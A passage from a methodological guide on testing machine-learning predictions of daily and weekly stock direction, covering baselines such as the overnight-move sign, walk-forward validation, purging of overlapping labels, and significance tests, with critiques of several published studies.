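For normal returns with zero mean, this can be written in terms of variance. If the two parts are independent and the overnight part supplies a share s of the total variance, the correlation between the overnight return and the whole day's return is √s. Putting √s in place of ρ in the persistence formula gives

H = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

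Even a small known part raises the hit rate substantially. A 5% share gives a hit rate of 57.2% and a 10% share gives 60.2%, both higher than most honest daily forecasts are likely to reach.

The known part may also come from another market. Zhang's rule predicts that an American share will move from one close to the next in the direction that London's FTSE index moved from one open to the next. The FTSE's opening price is available about 13 hours before the American close, and it reflects news that the previous American close could not, because London opens after New York has closed. Zhang applied the rule to seven shares and the price of Brent crude oil, chosen because they had tended to move with the FTSE. The rule was right 55.0% to 56.8% of the time in the first half of the data. The coefficients Zhang reports for the second half, 1,250 days, imply hit rates of 51.2% to 56.2%. A machine-learning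 model that receives any data from the morning of the target day should have to beat a rule of this kind.

### A 71% hit rate on SPY

In *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (Chen, 2026), the part of the price move already known at the open may account for the whole result. The models predicted whether SPY would close above the previous day's close, using the current day's opening price and the opening and closing prices of the previous two days. Chen used daily prices from February 1993 to March 2024 and tested on the last 800 trading days, retraining each model every day on all earlier data.

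Three of the models use decision trees. XGBoost and LightGBM build trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, while a random forest averages many trees built separately. Chen used these three models to forecast the closing price, then compared each forecast with the previous close to get a direction. A logistic regression forecast the direction itself. The number of predicted rises in the table is calculated from the precision and recall Chen reports for 799 forecasts.

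| Model or rule | Hit rate | Forecasts of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71.09% | not reported |
| Random forest | 61.20% | 328 |
| XGBoost | 58.45% | 276 |
| LightGBM | 52.82% | 167 |
| Always-up | 52.57% | 799 |
| Persistence | 50.25% | not reported |
| Random guess | 49.94% | not reported |

By the usual baselines, the logistic regression did very well, scoring 18.5 points above always predicting "up". The persistence baseline scored almost exactly what it would if each day's direction were independent of the last (p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of up days, or 50.1% here), so the models were not just following trends.

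But the features include yesterday's close and today's open, which together give the exact overnight move, and that move is part of the label. Chen discloses that the forecast comes after the open and describes the design as valid for studying predictability from open to close. The design cannot isolate that predictability because the label starts at the previous close. Chen also does not include the sign of the overnight move as a baseline, so its score has to be estimated.

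Perras and Wagner report the necessary figures for SPY from 2007 to 2023, and *Asynchronous ADRs* (Leung and Kang, 2016) reports them for June 2004 to June 2014. The last two columns below are calculated from their standard deviations. The overnight share is the overnight variance divided by the sum of the two variances.

| Source of the returns | Overnight standard deviation | Open-to-close standard deviation | Overnight share | Calculated hit rate of the overnight sign |
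|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perras and Wagner | 0.759% | 0.970% | 38% | 71.1% |
| Leung and Kang | 0.70% | 1.02% | 32% | 69.1% |

So a rule that needs no training could be expected to score about 69% to 71%, compared with 71.09% for the logistic regression. The match to the first row is partly luck, because the formula is approximate and neither period is the same as Chen's test period.

The assumption that the two parts are unrelated is fairly accurate. *The fine structure of volatility feedback II* (2013) found that, for individual shares, the overnight and open-to-close variances sum to within 2% of the daily variance, as they should if the parts are uncorrelated. For SPY, Perras and Wagner measured a correlation of 0.043 between the two parts. Allowing for this correlation raises the calculated hit rate to 72.0%.

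The assumption that returns are normally distributed is less well supported. Overnight returns have much fatter tails than open-to-close returns, so a few very large moves account for much of their variance, and the overnight part matters less on a typical day than its share of the variance suggests. Leung and Kang also calculated the overnight share of the squared moves for each day and found an average of 0.39. Under the normal formula, that average corresponds to a variance share of only 29% and a hit rate of 68%. The share also changes over time. Lou and colleagues found that most of the 2020 crash and rebound happened overnight, while the 2008 financial crisis happened more during the day.

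These adjustments leave an uncertainty of a few percentage points in either direction. Scoring the overnight sign on Chen's 799 days would give the exact answer. Until someone does that, the 71.09% is not evidence that the model predicted anything after the open. Changing the label to open-to-close would be an even better test, because the overnight move would no longer count towards the result.

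The overnight move may also explain why the simplest model did best. A logistic regression can reproduce the overnight move in dollars by giving today's open a positive weight and yesterday's close an equal negative one. A decision tree splits the data on one price at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a difference between two prices. Trees also cannot forecast a price above the highest one in their training data, which is a handicap when an index keeps reaching new highs. This would fit how rarely they predicted a rise. XGBoost did so on only 35% of days, although SPY rose on 52.57%.

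LightGBM's results show why one baseline is not enough. Its hit rate was almost the same as always-up's, with 422 correct forecasts against 420, but it was right on 25% of rising days and 84% of falling days, which gives a balanced accuracy of 54.3%. Its forecasts contained some information, probably about the overnight move, but it predicted too few rises for its hit rate to be much better than always-up's.

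Chen compared XGBoost with the random forest using McNemar's test (p = 0.076), which uses only the days when one model is right and the other is wrong. Comparing XGBoost with the overnight-sign baseline would have been more informative.

### When the hit rate reaches 100%

Chen also calculated XGBoost's hit rate on days when it predicted a move of at least a given size. Unlike the StockNet filter in the previous section, this selection is fair, because the predicted size is known at the time of the forecast.

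| Minimum predicted move | Days | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0% | 799 | 58.4% |
| 0.5% | 420 | 61.9% |
| 1.0% | 154 | 72.7% |
| 1.5% | 54 | 79.6% |
| 2.0% | 20 | 90.0% |
| 2.5% | 10 | 90.0% |
| 3.0% | 5 | 100.0% |
| 3.5% | 3 | 100.0% |

The two perfect scores come from five days and three days of forecasts, and the three days are among the five. Guessing by coin flip would get all five days right once in 32 attempts on average, and all three right once in eight. Chen warns against treating the scores at the top of the table as stable estimates.

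The rise in the middle of the table is based on enough days to take seriously, but the overnight rule would produce it too. If SPY has already moved by g overnight, the chance that the whole day ends in the same direction is Φ(g/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the open-to-close return. With Perras and Wagner's σ of 0.970%, the chance is 70% after an overnight move of 0.5%, 85% after 1% and 98% after 2%. A baseline for the 154 days on which XGBoost predicted at least 1% would have to be scored on those same days, and Chen's table doesn't include one.

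The part of the move already known before the forecast also inflates the other results. The logistic regression scored 81.10% on whether the day's high would exceed the previous day's high. A day's high cannot be below its opening price, so whenever SPY opened above the previous high, the answer was certain before the forecast. A trading simulation in an appendix, which Chen presents only as an illustration, returned 239.36% before costs, while SPY gained 34.63%. But the simulation credits each trade with the whole move from the previous close, including the part that happened before the trading decision.

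SPY was also a favourable case, not a typical one, as Chen acknowledges. Chen ran XGBoost on 541 American securities and ranked them by how well the hit rate held up across the thresholds. SPY came fourth for closing prices.

### Logistic regression on a few past returns

When every feature ends before the label begins, logistic regression makes a good baseline. It estimates the probability of a rise as

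P(rise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + bₖrₖ)))

where r₁ is the most recent return, r₂ the one before it, and so on. Training sets the constant a and the weights b. The model forecasts a rise whenever the expression a + b₁r₁ + … + bₖrₖ is positive.

Several of the rules above are special cases of this baseline. The model is always-up when all the weights are zero and the constant is positive. It is persistence when the constant is zero and the only nonzero weight is a positive one on the last return, and reversal when that weight is negative. A researcher who includes this baseline can use the training data to select or combine those rules, instead of picking one after seeing the test results. If a neural network or a tree model cannot beat it, there is no reason to think the extra complexity helped.

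A realistic example shows how little such a model may add. Suppose the last return is measured in standard deviations and training gives a = 0.12 and b₁ = −0.08. The constant corresponds to a base rate of 53%, and the weight to a correlation of about −0.05 between successive returns. The model then forecasts a fall only after a gain of more than 1.5 standard deviations. This happens on about 7% of days, and the probability of a fall on those days is about 51%. The model's expected hit rate is therefore about 0.1 percentage points higher than that of always-up, even though the pattern is real and the model's estimate of it is perfect.

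The regression should use only a few past returns, perhaps five, and the researcher should choose the number before looking at the test set. With fifty past returns and a short training period, the regression will fit noise and be easy to beat.

### Random traders

The baselines so far test hit rates, but many studies also report the profit from trading on their forecasts. In a rising market, a model can make money just by holding shares. Gui (2024), in *Machine learning in weekly movement prediction*, proposed comparing models with random traders, who decide by chance each week whether to own the share.

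Gui's main argument is that researchers choose their own benchmarks. Gui cites a review in which more than 87% of papers reported beating their benchmark, although the benchmarks differed from paper to paper. Every study could use random traders as a benchmark because they do not depend on any particular machine-learning model. Gui also considers buy-and-hold (owning the share throughout the test) too weak and impractical as a standard.

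For a test of T weeks there are 2^T possible sequences of owning and not owning the share, or about a million for 20 weeks. A sequence earns the market's return Rₜ in the weeks it holds the share and nothing in the others. The benchmark is the average final value over all the sequences. Gui thought that listing them would become impractical for longer tests, but there is no need to list them. Because every week is in half of the sequences, whatever happens in the other weeks, the average is exactly

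E = (1 + R₁/2) × (1 + R₂/2) × … × (1 + R_T/2)

For example, if a share gains 10% one week and loses 5% the next, the four possible sequences of holding the share or cash end at 1.000, 1.100, 0.950 and 1.045. Their average is 1.02375, which equals 1.05 × 0.975. The benchmark is therefore the same as keeping half of one's money in the share every week.

A random-trading benchmark is easy to beat in a rising market. Gui tested eight kinds of model on three American indexes and six large technology shares, using weekly data from January 2021 to May 2024, with the last 20 weeks as the test set. In those weeks, the random traders made money on all three indexes and on every share except Apple. Even random traders who were right in only 40% of weeks made a profit, on average, on all three indexes. Holding an index would have earned roughly twice the benchmark, so buy-and-hold was the harder test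 here.

Only one of the eight models, a neural network, beat the benchmark on all nine series. On the indexes, every model beat it except logistic regression on the S&P 500. Gui concluded that weekly forecasting can be feasible and profitable, but acknowledged that the results ignored trading costs. A 20-week test is too short to support much of this. One forecast changes the hit rate by five percentage points, and guessing by coin flip would get at least 12 of 20 weeks right about a quarter of the time. Some of the models did about that well on the indexes, with hit rates of roughly 60%. The nine series also aren't independent tests, because American indexes and large technology shares tend to rise and fall together.

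Random traders make a better baseline if they own the share as often as the model does. If the model is in the market for a fraction f of the weeks, the traders' average final value is close to the product of the terms (1 + f × Rₜ). Suppose an index rises steadily by 12% over 20 weeks. Gui's benchmark returns 5.8%. A model with no skill that is in the market for 18 of the 20 weeks returns 10.7%, and appears to beat the benchmark by almost five percentage points. Matched random traders also return 10.7%, so the model has no advantage over them.

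The simplest way to create random traders is to shuffle the model's own record of holding and not holding the share, say 10,000 times. Moving whole holding periods instead of single weeks keeps the number of trades close to the model's, so trading costs affect both sides about equally. The researcher can then count how many shuffled records earned more than the model. Beating their average is not enough, because about half of all random traders do that too.

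## Splitting the data in time order

A model's hit rate depends partly on which days the researcher keeps for the test. The simplest fair choice is a single chronological split, but the result then depends on one period of history. Gui's 20 test weeks, for example, fell in a rising market, so they provide little evidence of how the same models would do in a falling one. Walk-forward validation repeats the split at many dates, training the model for each forecast only on data from before that forecast.

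### Walk-forward validation step by step

Suppose a researcher has ten years of daily data, from 2016 to 2025.

1. Set the initial training window, here 2016 to 2019, and the length of the test block, here one year.
2. Tune inside the training window only. Train each version of the model on 2016 to 2018, compare the versions on 2019 and keep the best one.
3. Refit that version on all four years.
4. Forecast every day of 2020 without changing the model, and store the forecasts.
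5. Step forward one year, so that 2020 joins the training data, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2021. Continue to the end of 2025.
6. Pool the stored forecasts from all six test years, calculate one hit rate, and score the baselines on the same days.

The pooled hit rate is the number of correct forecasts across all blocks divided by the total number of forecasts, not the average of the blocks' hit rates. If a model gets 130 of 250 forecasts right in one block and 30 of 50 in another, its pooled hit rate is 53.3%, while the average of 52% and 60% is 56%. Each block's hit rate is still worth reporting, because a pooled 53% may come from one very good year.

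The length of the step should match how often someone using the model would retrain it. Chen stepped forward one day at a time. Yearly steps need far less computing, but by December the model's newest training data is about a year old. If the researcher changes the model after seeing the pooled result and runs everything again, the test years have become tuning data, a problem covered in a later section.

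The length of the initial window involves a trade-off between training data and test coverage. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that if every model trains only on the past, the smallest training window and the tested period cannot add up to more than the whole sample. With four of ten years in the initial window, the tests can cover at most 60% of the data. A shorter window would let the tests cover more kinds of market, but the first models would have less to learn from. Li points out that training on less data makes the pooled result understate the performance of a model that will eventually train on all ten years. It also favours simple models, since complex ones usually need more data to perform at their best. For this reason, Li recommends showing how performance changes with the size of the training window.

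### Expanding and rolling windows

The training window in the procedure above expands from four years at the first test to nine at the last. A rolling window stays the same length by dropping the oldest year whenever it adds a new one. With a four-year rolling window, the model that forecasts 2021 trains on 2017 to 2020.

The case for an expanding window is that signals in returns are weak, so estimating them takes a lot of data. Suppose a feature has a true correlation of 0.05 with the next day's return. An estimate from three years of daily data has a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of about 0.036, so it has the wrong sign about one time in twelve. With ten years of data, the standard error is 0.020, and the sign is wrong less than one time in a hundred.

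A rolling window can help when markets change. Suppose the correlation was +0.05 for seven years and has been −0.05 for the last three, perhaps because traders discovered the pattern and traded on it too heavily. The expanding window averages the two periods and gives an estimate of about +0.02, which has the wrong sign for the future. The three-year window contains only data from the new period, and its estimate has the right sign about nine times in ten. Immediately after the change, though, both windows still consist of old data, so both models are wrong.

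Nobody knows in advance how stable a relation will be, so it is reasonable to tune the window length in step 2, like any other setting. A researcher who tries different window lengths on the test set and reports the best result has tuned on the test set.

Wang (2014), in *Stock price direction prediction by directly using prices data*, used rolling windows in response to studies that tested a model only once. Wang gave two examples, both using support vector machines. Kim (2003) reported a best hit rate of 57.8% on a Korean index, and Huang and colleagues (2005) reported 75% on Japan's Nikkei 225. Wang objected that researchers often tested on the training data or on samples too small to represent the full range of market behaviour.

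Wang's own data covered the Korean KOSPI 200 and Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 2002 to 2011. In each of seven rounds, Wang trained on three years of data and tested on the next year. The first round used 2002 to 2004 for training and 2005 for testing, and the last used 2008 to 2010 for training and 2011 for testing. Wang preferred this to keeping all the earlier data because old observations were probably no longer relevant in a fast-changing market.

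In the fourth round, Wang trained the models on three calmer years and tested them on 2008, the year of the financial crisis. The support vector machine did only moderately well that year. A neural network given the same inputs performed so differently on the two indexes that Wang called it untrustworthy. A single test on another year would not have shown either result.

Wang copied the penalty for the support vector machine from earlier studies instead of tuning it, so the test years did not affect that choice. But Wang used all ten years, including the test years, to decide how many principal components to keep. These components condense the returns of many shares into a few series. Including the test years probably had little effect, but in a strict walk-forward test this decision also belongs in step 2. Wang used a random walk as the benchmark, but always-up would have been more informative.

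### How shuffling lets a model copy the answer

In many fields, researchers shuffle their examples before splitting them. A common method is five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Shuffling does no harm if the examples are patients with unrelated illnesses, but with trading days it puts a training day immediately before or after almost every test day.

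This matters most when labels cover several days. For example, a label might compare today's close with the close ten trading days later. Monday's label then covers the daily returns from Tuesday through the Monday two weeks later. Tuesday's label drops the first of those returns and adds a new one at the end, so the two labels share nine of their ten daily returns. If the price gains 3.0% over Monday's ten days, and the dropped return is +0.4% and the new one is −0.6%, Tuesday's ten-day gain is still about 2.0%, so both labels are "up".

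Suppose the price is a random walk, so that no model can do better than 50% without using future data. With ten-day labels, the returns that determine the labels of two days d days apart have correlation ρ = (10 − d)/10, or zero if the days are ten or more days apart. The formula from the first section, 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, then gives the hit rate from copying the other day's label.

| Days apart | Daily returns in common | Hit rate from copying |
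|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 85.6% |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 79.5% |
| 5 | 5 of 10 | 66.7% |
| 9 | 1 of 10 | 53.2% |
| 10 | none | 50.0% |

A nearest-neighbour model finds the training example whose features are most similar to those of the test day and copies its outcome as the forecast. Many market features, such as a 20-day average return, hardly change from one day to the next, so the most similar example is often the day before or the day after. In a shuffled five-fold split, 96% of test days have at least one of those two days in the training set.

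Li ran this experiment on 3,000 simulated daily returns with no pattern in them. The labels were 20-day returns, and the features were four moving averages of past returns. The true correlation between a model's forecasts and the outcomes is therefore zero, and the table gives the correlation measured for a nearest-neighbour model, averaged over eight runs.

| Split | Correlation | Standard error |
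|---|---|---|
| Five folds, shuffled | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Five folds, each an unbroken period | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| The same, with a 20-day gap on each side of the test block | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Walk-forward, with a 20-day gap | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20% as the test set, with a 20-day gap | 0.044 | 0.028 |

By the same formula, a correlation of 0.318 corresponds to a hit rate of about 60%, which would look like a good result in a direction study. This rate is well below what copying adjacent days would give, because the most similar example is not always from an adjacent day.

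In these tests, the false correlation depends far more on how close the future data are to the test day than on how much of them the model trains on. The unbroken folds in the second row train on just as much data from after the test period, but only test days near the edge of a block have training days close enough to share their returns. Li also varied the distance directly by removing the training days nearest each test day. The false correlation was 0.340 with no days removed, 0.134 with two removed on each side, 0.023 with eight, and zero with about fourteen or more.

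This result depends on the simulated market staying the same throughout. In a real market, training on data from 2009 gives a model information about the aftermath of the 2008 crisis that no forecaster could have had in 2008, and removing a few weeks of data does not change that. Unbroken folds are therefore better suited to comparing settings inside the training window than to estimating the hit rate a user could expect.

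### Purging and the embargo

Purging means removing every training example whose label overlaps in time with a label in the test block. Suppose the labels again span ten trading days and the test block runs from Monday 6 October to Friday 31 October 2025.

The label for Monday 22 September ends at the close on 6 October, just as the first test label begins, so 22 September can stay in the training set. The label for 23 September ends a day later and includes the return of 7 October, which is also part of the first test label. The researcher therefore removes the nine trading days from 23 September to 3 October. Someone making a real forecast at the close on 6 October also couldn't have trained a model on those nine days, because their labels would not yet be known.

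Walk-forward validation needs no further step, because the training data end before the test block begins. In cross-validation, training data resume after the block, so the researcher also has to remove the examples there that overlap with the test labels. The last test label runs from the close on 31 October to the close on 14 November, so the examples to remove are those from the nine trading days from 3 to 13 November.

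An embargo extends the gap after the test block. The label for 14 November no longer overlaps with any test label, but a 20-day average calculated that day still consists mostly of test-period returns, and volatility that rose during the test period may still be high. With an embargo of five trading days, the researcher also removes 14 to 20 November, and the training data start again on 21 November.

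The right length for the embargo depends on how long past data keep affecting the features and the market. Li suggests estimating how many days it takes for the dependence between observations to fade, then adding two to three times that number to the length of the label. If the dependence fades over about five days, a ten-day label needs a total gap of 20 to 25 days after the block. A gap of that length removes little of a ten-year daily dataset, but with labels of a year or more, purging can remove a large part of the training set.

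Published studies apply these gaps in different ways. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) describes purging five days on each side of every test block. Its authors acknowledge that this sometimes tests a model on data older than its training data, which no practitioner would do, so for some analyses they train on an earlier period and test on a later one. Ma, whose gold forecasts have one-day labels, rejected random splits because the inputs were overlapping windows of past prices. Ma divided the data into blocks of 30 trading days, used the earliest 70% of blocks for training and the last 15% for testing, and left at least 20 trading days between the parts. Ma also calls this gap an embargo, although it comes before the test set, so readers should check the dates rather than rely on the word.

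### A perfect record on predicted falls

*A refined methodological approach* (Sürek and Lau, 2025) combines overlapping labels with a random split. It uses XGBoost to forecast whether the S&P 500, including dividends, will gain or lose over the next 12 months. The paper reports a hit rate of 91.67% for its best models, and every fall those models predicted happened.

In some respects the design is more careful than most. Sürek and Lau compared their models with the majority-class rate, not with 50%, and they published the full counts of right and wrong forecasts. Of the 60 monthly observations in the test set, 50 were followed by a gain and 10 by a loss, so always-up would have scored 83.3%. The best models predicted five falls and were right each time, but missed the other five. The 100% comes from those five forecasts, which also account for the whole difference between the models' 55 correct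 forecasts and always-up's 50.

The 60 test observations also represent far fewer than 60 separate outcomes. The data consist of 410 monthly rows from November 1987 to February 2022, each labelled with the return over the following 12 months, so they cover only about 34 non-overlapping years. Sürek and Lau drew the test rows at random and did not list them, but 60 random rows out of 410 contain, on average, about 23 that are at least 12 months apart. A single bad month can turn up to twelve consecutive labels negative, so the five correctly predicted falls may all come from one or two market declines.

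The random draw also put 70% of the rows into the training set, so about 91% of test months had at least one adjacent month there, with a label based on 11 of the same 12 monthly returns. If monthly returns are independent and normally distributed, and 83.3% of 12-month periods end in a gain, a rule that uses only dates and training labels, copying the label of the training month closest in time, would have an expected hit rate of about 92%. This matches the hit rate of the best XGBoost models.

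XGBoost could have copied its answers, although this does not prove that it did. Many of its features were 12-month changes, which are similar in adjacent months, and the two final models used 9,500 and 22,000 rounds of tree-building on fewer than 300 training rows. A logistic regression, which is too rigid to memorise individual months, scored 83.75% and 86.25% at the two thresholds that Sürek and Lau tried. Always-up would have scored 83.75% on the regression's test set, which was a separate random draw of about 80 rows. The gap between the two methods could have come from copying or from a real nonlinear pattern that only XGBoost could find.

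Sürek and Lau argue that testing on data outside the training sample reduces the concern about overfitting, but it does so very little when overlapping labels are split at random. A chronological split with a 12-month gap would show whether the models had copied from overlapping training labels. However, the test set, the last 15% of the data, would hold only about five separate years, too few to show that a model can predict falls. A walk-forward test starting halfway through the data would have about 17. Long-horizon forecasts are hard to test with any split because history contains so few long periods.

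### Two much-cited studies of daily direction

Older studies with one-day labels also report high hit rates. Kara, Boyacioglu and Baykan (2011), in *Predicting direction of stock price index movement*, forecast the daily direction of the Istanbul Stock Exchange's National 100 index from ten technical indicators (quantities calculated from past prices, such as moving averages and momentum). Their neural network averaged a hit rate of 75.74% and their support vector machine 71.52%. By the formula used above, a hit rate of 75.74% would mean that the forecasts explained about half the variance of the index's daily returns. Fama found that past returns explained less than 1% of the variance for individual shares.

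The value of these figures depends on how Kara and colleagues divided the days between training and testing, and on whether the indicators for a given day already included that day's closing price. The paper's abstract omits both details.

The first could explain only a little. Successive one-day labels share no returns, so a model cannot copy a test day's label from neighbouring days as it can with ten-day labels. Shuffling could still help a model that can identify the period a test day comes from. Suppose an index rises on 57% of days in the first half of the data and 47% in the second. Always forecasting a rise would score 52%. A model trained on shuffled days from both halves could use a moving average, measured in index points, to distinguish the two halves. It would score 55% by forecasting rises in the first half and falls in the second.

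The timing of the indicators could matter much more. On a random walk, the rule "forecast a rise if the close is above its ten-day average" has an expected hit rate of 50% if the close and the average both come from the day before, but 68% if both include the close of the day being forecast. A model that combines several such indicators could do better still. The 75.74% figure is therefore not a reliable standard for other models until both details have been checked in the full paper, though none of this is evidence that Kara and colleagues made either mistake.

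*Predicting Stock and Stock Price Index Movement using Trend Deterministic Data Preparation* (Patel, Shah and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network, a support vector machine, a random forest and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature as separate evidence. The data covered two Indian companies, Reliance Industries and Infosys, and two Indian indexes, the CNX Nifty and the S&P BSE Sensex, from 2003 to 2012. The features were ten technical indicators calculated from daily opening, high, low and closing prices.

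The random forest did best overall when the indicators were ordinary numbers. Patel and colleagues then converted each indicator into a signal of an upward or downward trend, and all four models improved. If the indicators ended the day before, the conversion may have removed noise and made a real pattern easier to learn. But the conversion would also help if the indicators included the predicted day's close, because the signal "above its ten-day average" alone then predicts the day's direction correctly 68% of the time. The improvement fits both explanations. Recalculating every indicator using data only up to the previous close, and testing in time order, would show which is right.

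## Testing whether a hit rate beats chance and the baseline

Even with a sound label and a split in time order, a model with no skill can score well above 50% by luck, especially in a short test. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the model's true hit rate is 50%, and calculates how probable a result at least this good would be if the hypothesis were true. That probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 5%. A p-value of 3% means that 3% of models with no skill would do at least this well, not that the model has a 3% chance of having no skill.

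Four tests are common in direction studies, and they are not interchangeable.

| Test | What it can show | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial | The hit rate is above a fixed figure, such as 50% | The number of forecasts and hits |
| Pesaran–Timmermann | The forecasts are related to the outcomes, allowing for how often the model predicts a rise | The number of rises and falls, forecast and actual |
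| McNemar | One method gets more days right than another | Both methods' forecasts for the same days |
| Diebold–Mariano | One method has a lower average loss, such as squared error | Both methods' losses on the same days |

### The binomial test and a 73% hit rate

If each forecast is right with probability p₀, independently of the others, the probability of at least k hits in N forecasts is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(N, j) × p₀ʲ × (1 − p₀)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to N

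where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j forecasts are right. This is the binomial test, and p₀ is usually 50%.

The much-cited paper *Forecasting stock market movement direction with support vector machine* (2005) shows what the test can and cannot establish. Huang, Nakamori and Wang used a support vector machine to forecast whether Japan's Nikkei 225 index would rise or fall over the coming week. They compared it with linear discriminant analysis, which separates rises from falls with a straight boundary; quadratic discriminant analysis, which allows a curved one; and the Elman network, a simple recurrent neural network. *Stock Index Predictions with Machine Learning* (2009), a blog post about the study, lists the hit rates and the two inputs, the previous week's values of the S&P 500 and the yen's exchange rate against the dollar.

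The data covered 676 weeks from 1990 to 2002, but the test set appears to have been only 36 weeks. The last three columns below are calculated on that assumption.

| Method | Reported hit rate | Nearest number of hits | 95% interval | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 73% | 26 | 56% to 84% | 0.6% |
| Elman network | 69% | 25 | 53% to 82% | 1.4% |
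| Quadratic discriminant | 69% | 25 | 53% to 82% | 1.4% |
| Linear discriminant | 55% | 20 | 40% to 70% | 31% |
| Random walk | 50% | 18 | 34% to 66% | 57% |

The fit is imperfect, since 26 of 36 is 72.2%. In a 52-week test, 38 hits would give 73.1% and an interval of 60% to 83%, so the exact length of the test matters little here.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better in small samples than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors":

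[H + z²/2N ± z × √(H(1 − H)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

where H is the observed hit rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a researcher repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true hit rate.

The support vector machine therefore did better than a coin flip plausibly would, but its true hit rate could be anywhere from 56% to 84%. It predicted about one more week correctly than the neural network did. Huang and colleagues also combined the support vector machine with the other methods and found that the combination did best. That result is probably the source of the 75% that Wang cited, which would be 27 of 36 weeks, one more than the support vector machine alone.

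A hit rate can also beat a coin flip without beating the baseline. The Nikkei lost more than three quarters of its value between the start of 1990 and the end of 2002, so an obvious baseline is to predict a fall every week. If the index fell in 21 of the 36 test weeks, that rule would have scored 58%. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 58% would get at least 26 weeks right about 6% of the time, so the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

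A low p-value also doesn't show where the hits came from. New York's Friday session takes place after Tokyo has closed, so the Nikkei can react only on Monday morning. If the weeks ran from one Friday's close to the next, the previous week's S&P 500 would contain some legitimate information about the Nikkei's move in the coming week. But much of that move would be over by Monday's open, before anyone could trade on it in Tokyo. Reading notes on the website Reasonable Deviations also criticise the paper's small dataset and vague experimental design, including the lack of detail about the settings used for the comparisons.

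### How many forecasts a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an edge that really exists. For a one-sided binomial test against 50% at the 5% level, the number of forecasts needed for 80% power is approximately

N = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(H(1 − H))) / (H − 0.5)]²

where H is now the true hit rate. The 1.645 sets the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 sets the 80% power.

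| True hit rate | Forecasts needed | Years of daily forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 0.6 |
| 55% | 620 | 2.4 |
| 53% | 1,700 | 7 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 15 |
| 51% | 15,500 | 61 |

Halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it. An edge of two or three percentage points, the plausible size suggested in the first section, takes 7 to 15 years of daily forecasts to detect reliably. With weekly forecasts, even a true hit rate of 55% takes about 12 years to detect.

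A short test also exaggerates the edges it detects. In 36 weeks, a forecaster needs at least 24 hits, or 67%, for a significant result. A model with a true hit rate of 55% reaches that threshold about 11% of the time, and whenever it does, its measured hit rate is at least 11 points too high. If researchers mostly publish significant results, many hit rates published from short tests will fail to replicate. Because a model with real skill can so easily miss the threshold, a nonsignificant result in a short test is weak evidence about whether the model has skill. The confidence interval is more informative because it shows how large an edge the data still allow.

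### When a model mostly predicts rises

A binomial test against 50% gives too much credit to a model that predicts a rise on most days in a rising market. Suppose that the price rises on 275 of 500 days and the model forecasts a rise on 450 of them, with these results:

| | Price rose | Price fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a rise | 250 | 200 | 450 |
| Forecast a fall | 25 | 25 | 50 |
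| Total | 275 | 225 | 500 |

The model's hit rate is 55%, and coin flips would do at least as well only about 1.4% of the time. But as the section on baselines showed, an uninformed model with these proportions has an expected hit rate of 54%, which is only five fewer hits.

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, derived a test that makes this correction. In the version that statsmodels, a statistics library for the programming language Python, uses, the statistic is

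S = (H − H*) / √(V − W)

with

H* = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

V = H*(1 − H*) / N

W = [(2p − 1)² × q(1 − q) + (2q − 1)² × p(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the share of days on which the price rose, q is the share on which the model forecast a rise, and H* is the hit rate expected if forecasts and outcomes are unrelated. V is the variance the hit rate would have if H* were a fixed number, and W corrects for estimating H* from the same data. If forecasts and outcomes are unrelated and the sample is large, S follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.645 is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

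In the example, V is 0.000497 and W is 0.000319, so the denominator is 0.0133 and

S = (0.55 − 0.54) / 0.0133 = 0.75

An unskilled model would do at least this well about 23% of the time.

V − W simplifies to 4p(1 − p)q(1 − q)/N, so S equals √N times the Matthews correlation coefficient, the measure that Ma used for gold forecasts. A reader can therefore test a published coefficient without the underlying forecasts. The coefficient must exceed 0.074 over 500 days, or 0.052 over 1,000, to be significant.

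The test cannot assess always-up itself, because a forecast that never changes cannot be related to the outcomes. If q is 1, the numerator and the denominator are both zero. R Documentation's page for *dac_test*, a function for the statistical language R, includes a warning that the test does not work with constant forecasts.

However, a model can get a significant result without beating always-up. When Chen's LightGBM model from the section on baselines forecast a rise, it was right 63% of the time, compared with a base rate of 52.57%. Its Pesaran–Timmermann statistic is 3.0, which is strong evidence that the forecasts contained information, yet the model had only two more hits than always-up.

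With more than two outcomes, such as rise, fall and unchanged, the test also differs from the standard chi-squared test of independence. If a model forecasts "unchanged" before most rises and "rise" before most unchanged days, its forecasts are closely related to the outcomes but mostly wrong. The chi-squared test would detect that relation, whereas Pesaran and Timmermann's test measures only whether more forecasts are correct than expected by chance. They note that the chi-squared test is generally the more conservative test of predictive skill.

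### Comparing two methods on the same days

To find out whether a model has a higher hit rate than a baseline, a researcher should compare them day by day. McNemar's test does this, using only the days on which one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose a model gets 540 of 1,000 days right and a baseline gets 520:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 430 | 110 |
| Model wrong | 90 | 370 |

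The two differ on 200 days, and the model is right on 110 of them. If the methods were equally good, each would be right on about half of those days, as with coin flips. Writing b for the days on which only the model is right and c for the days on which only the baseline is right, the statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

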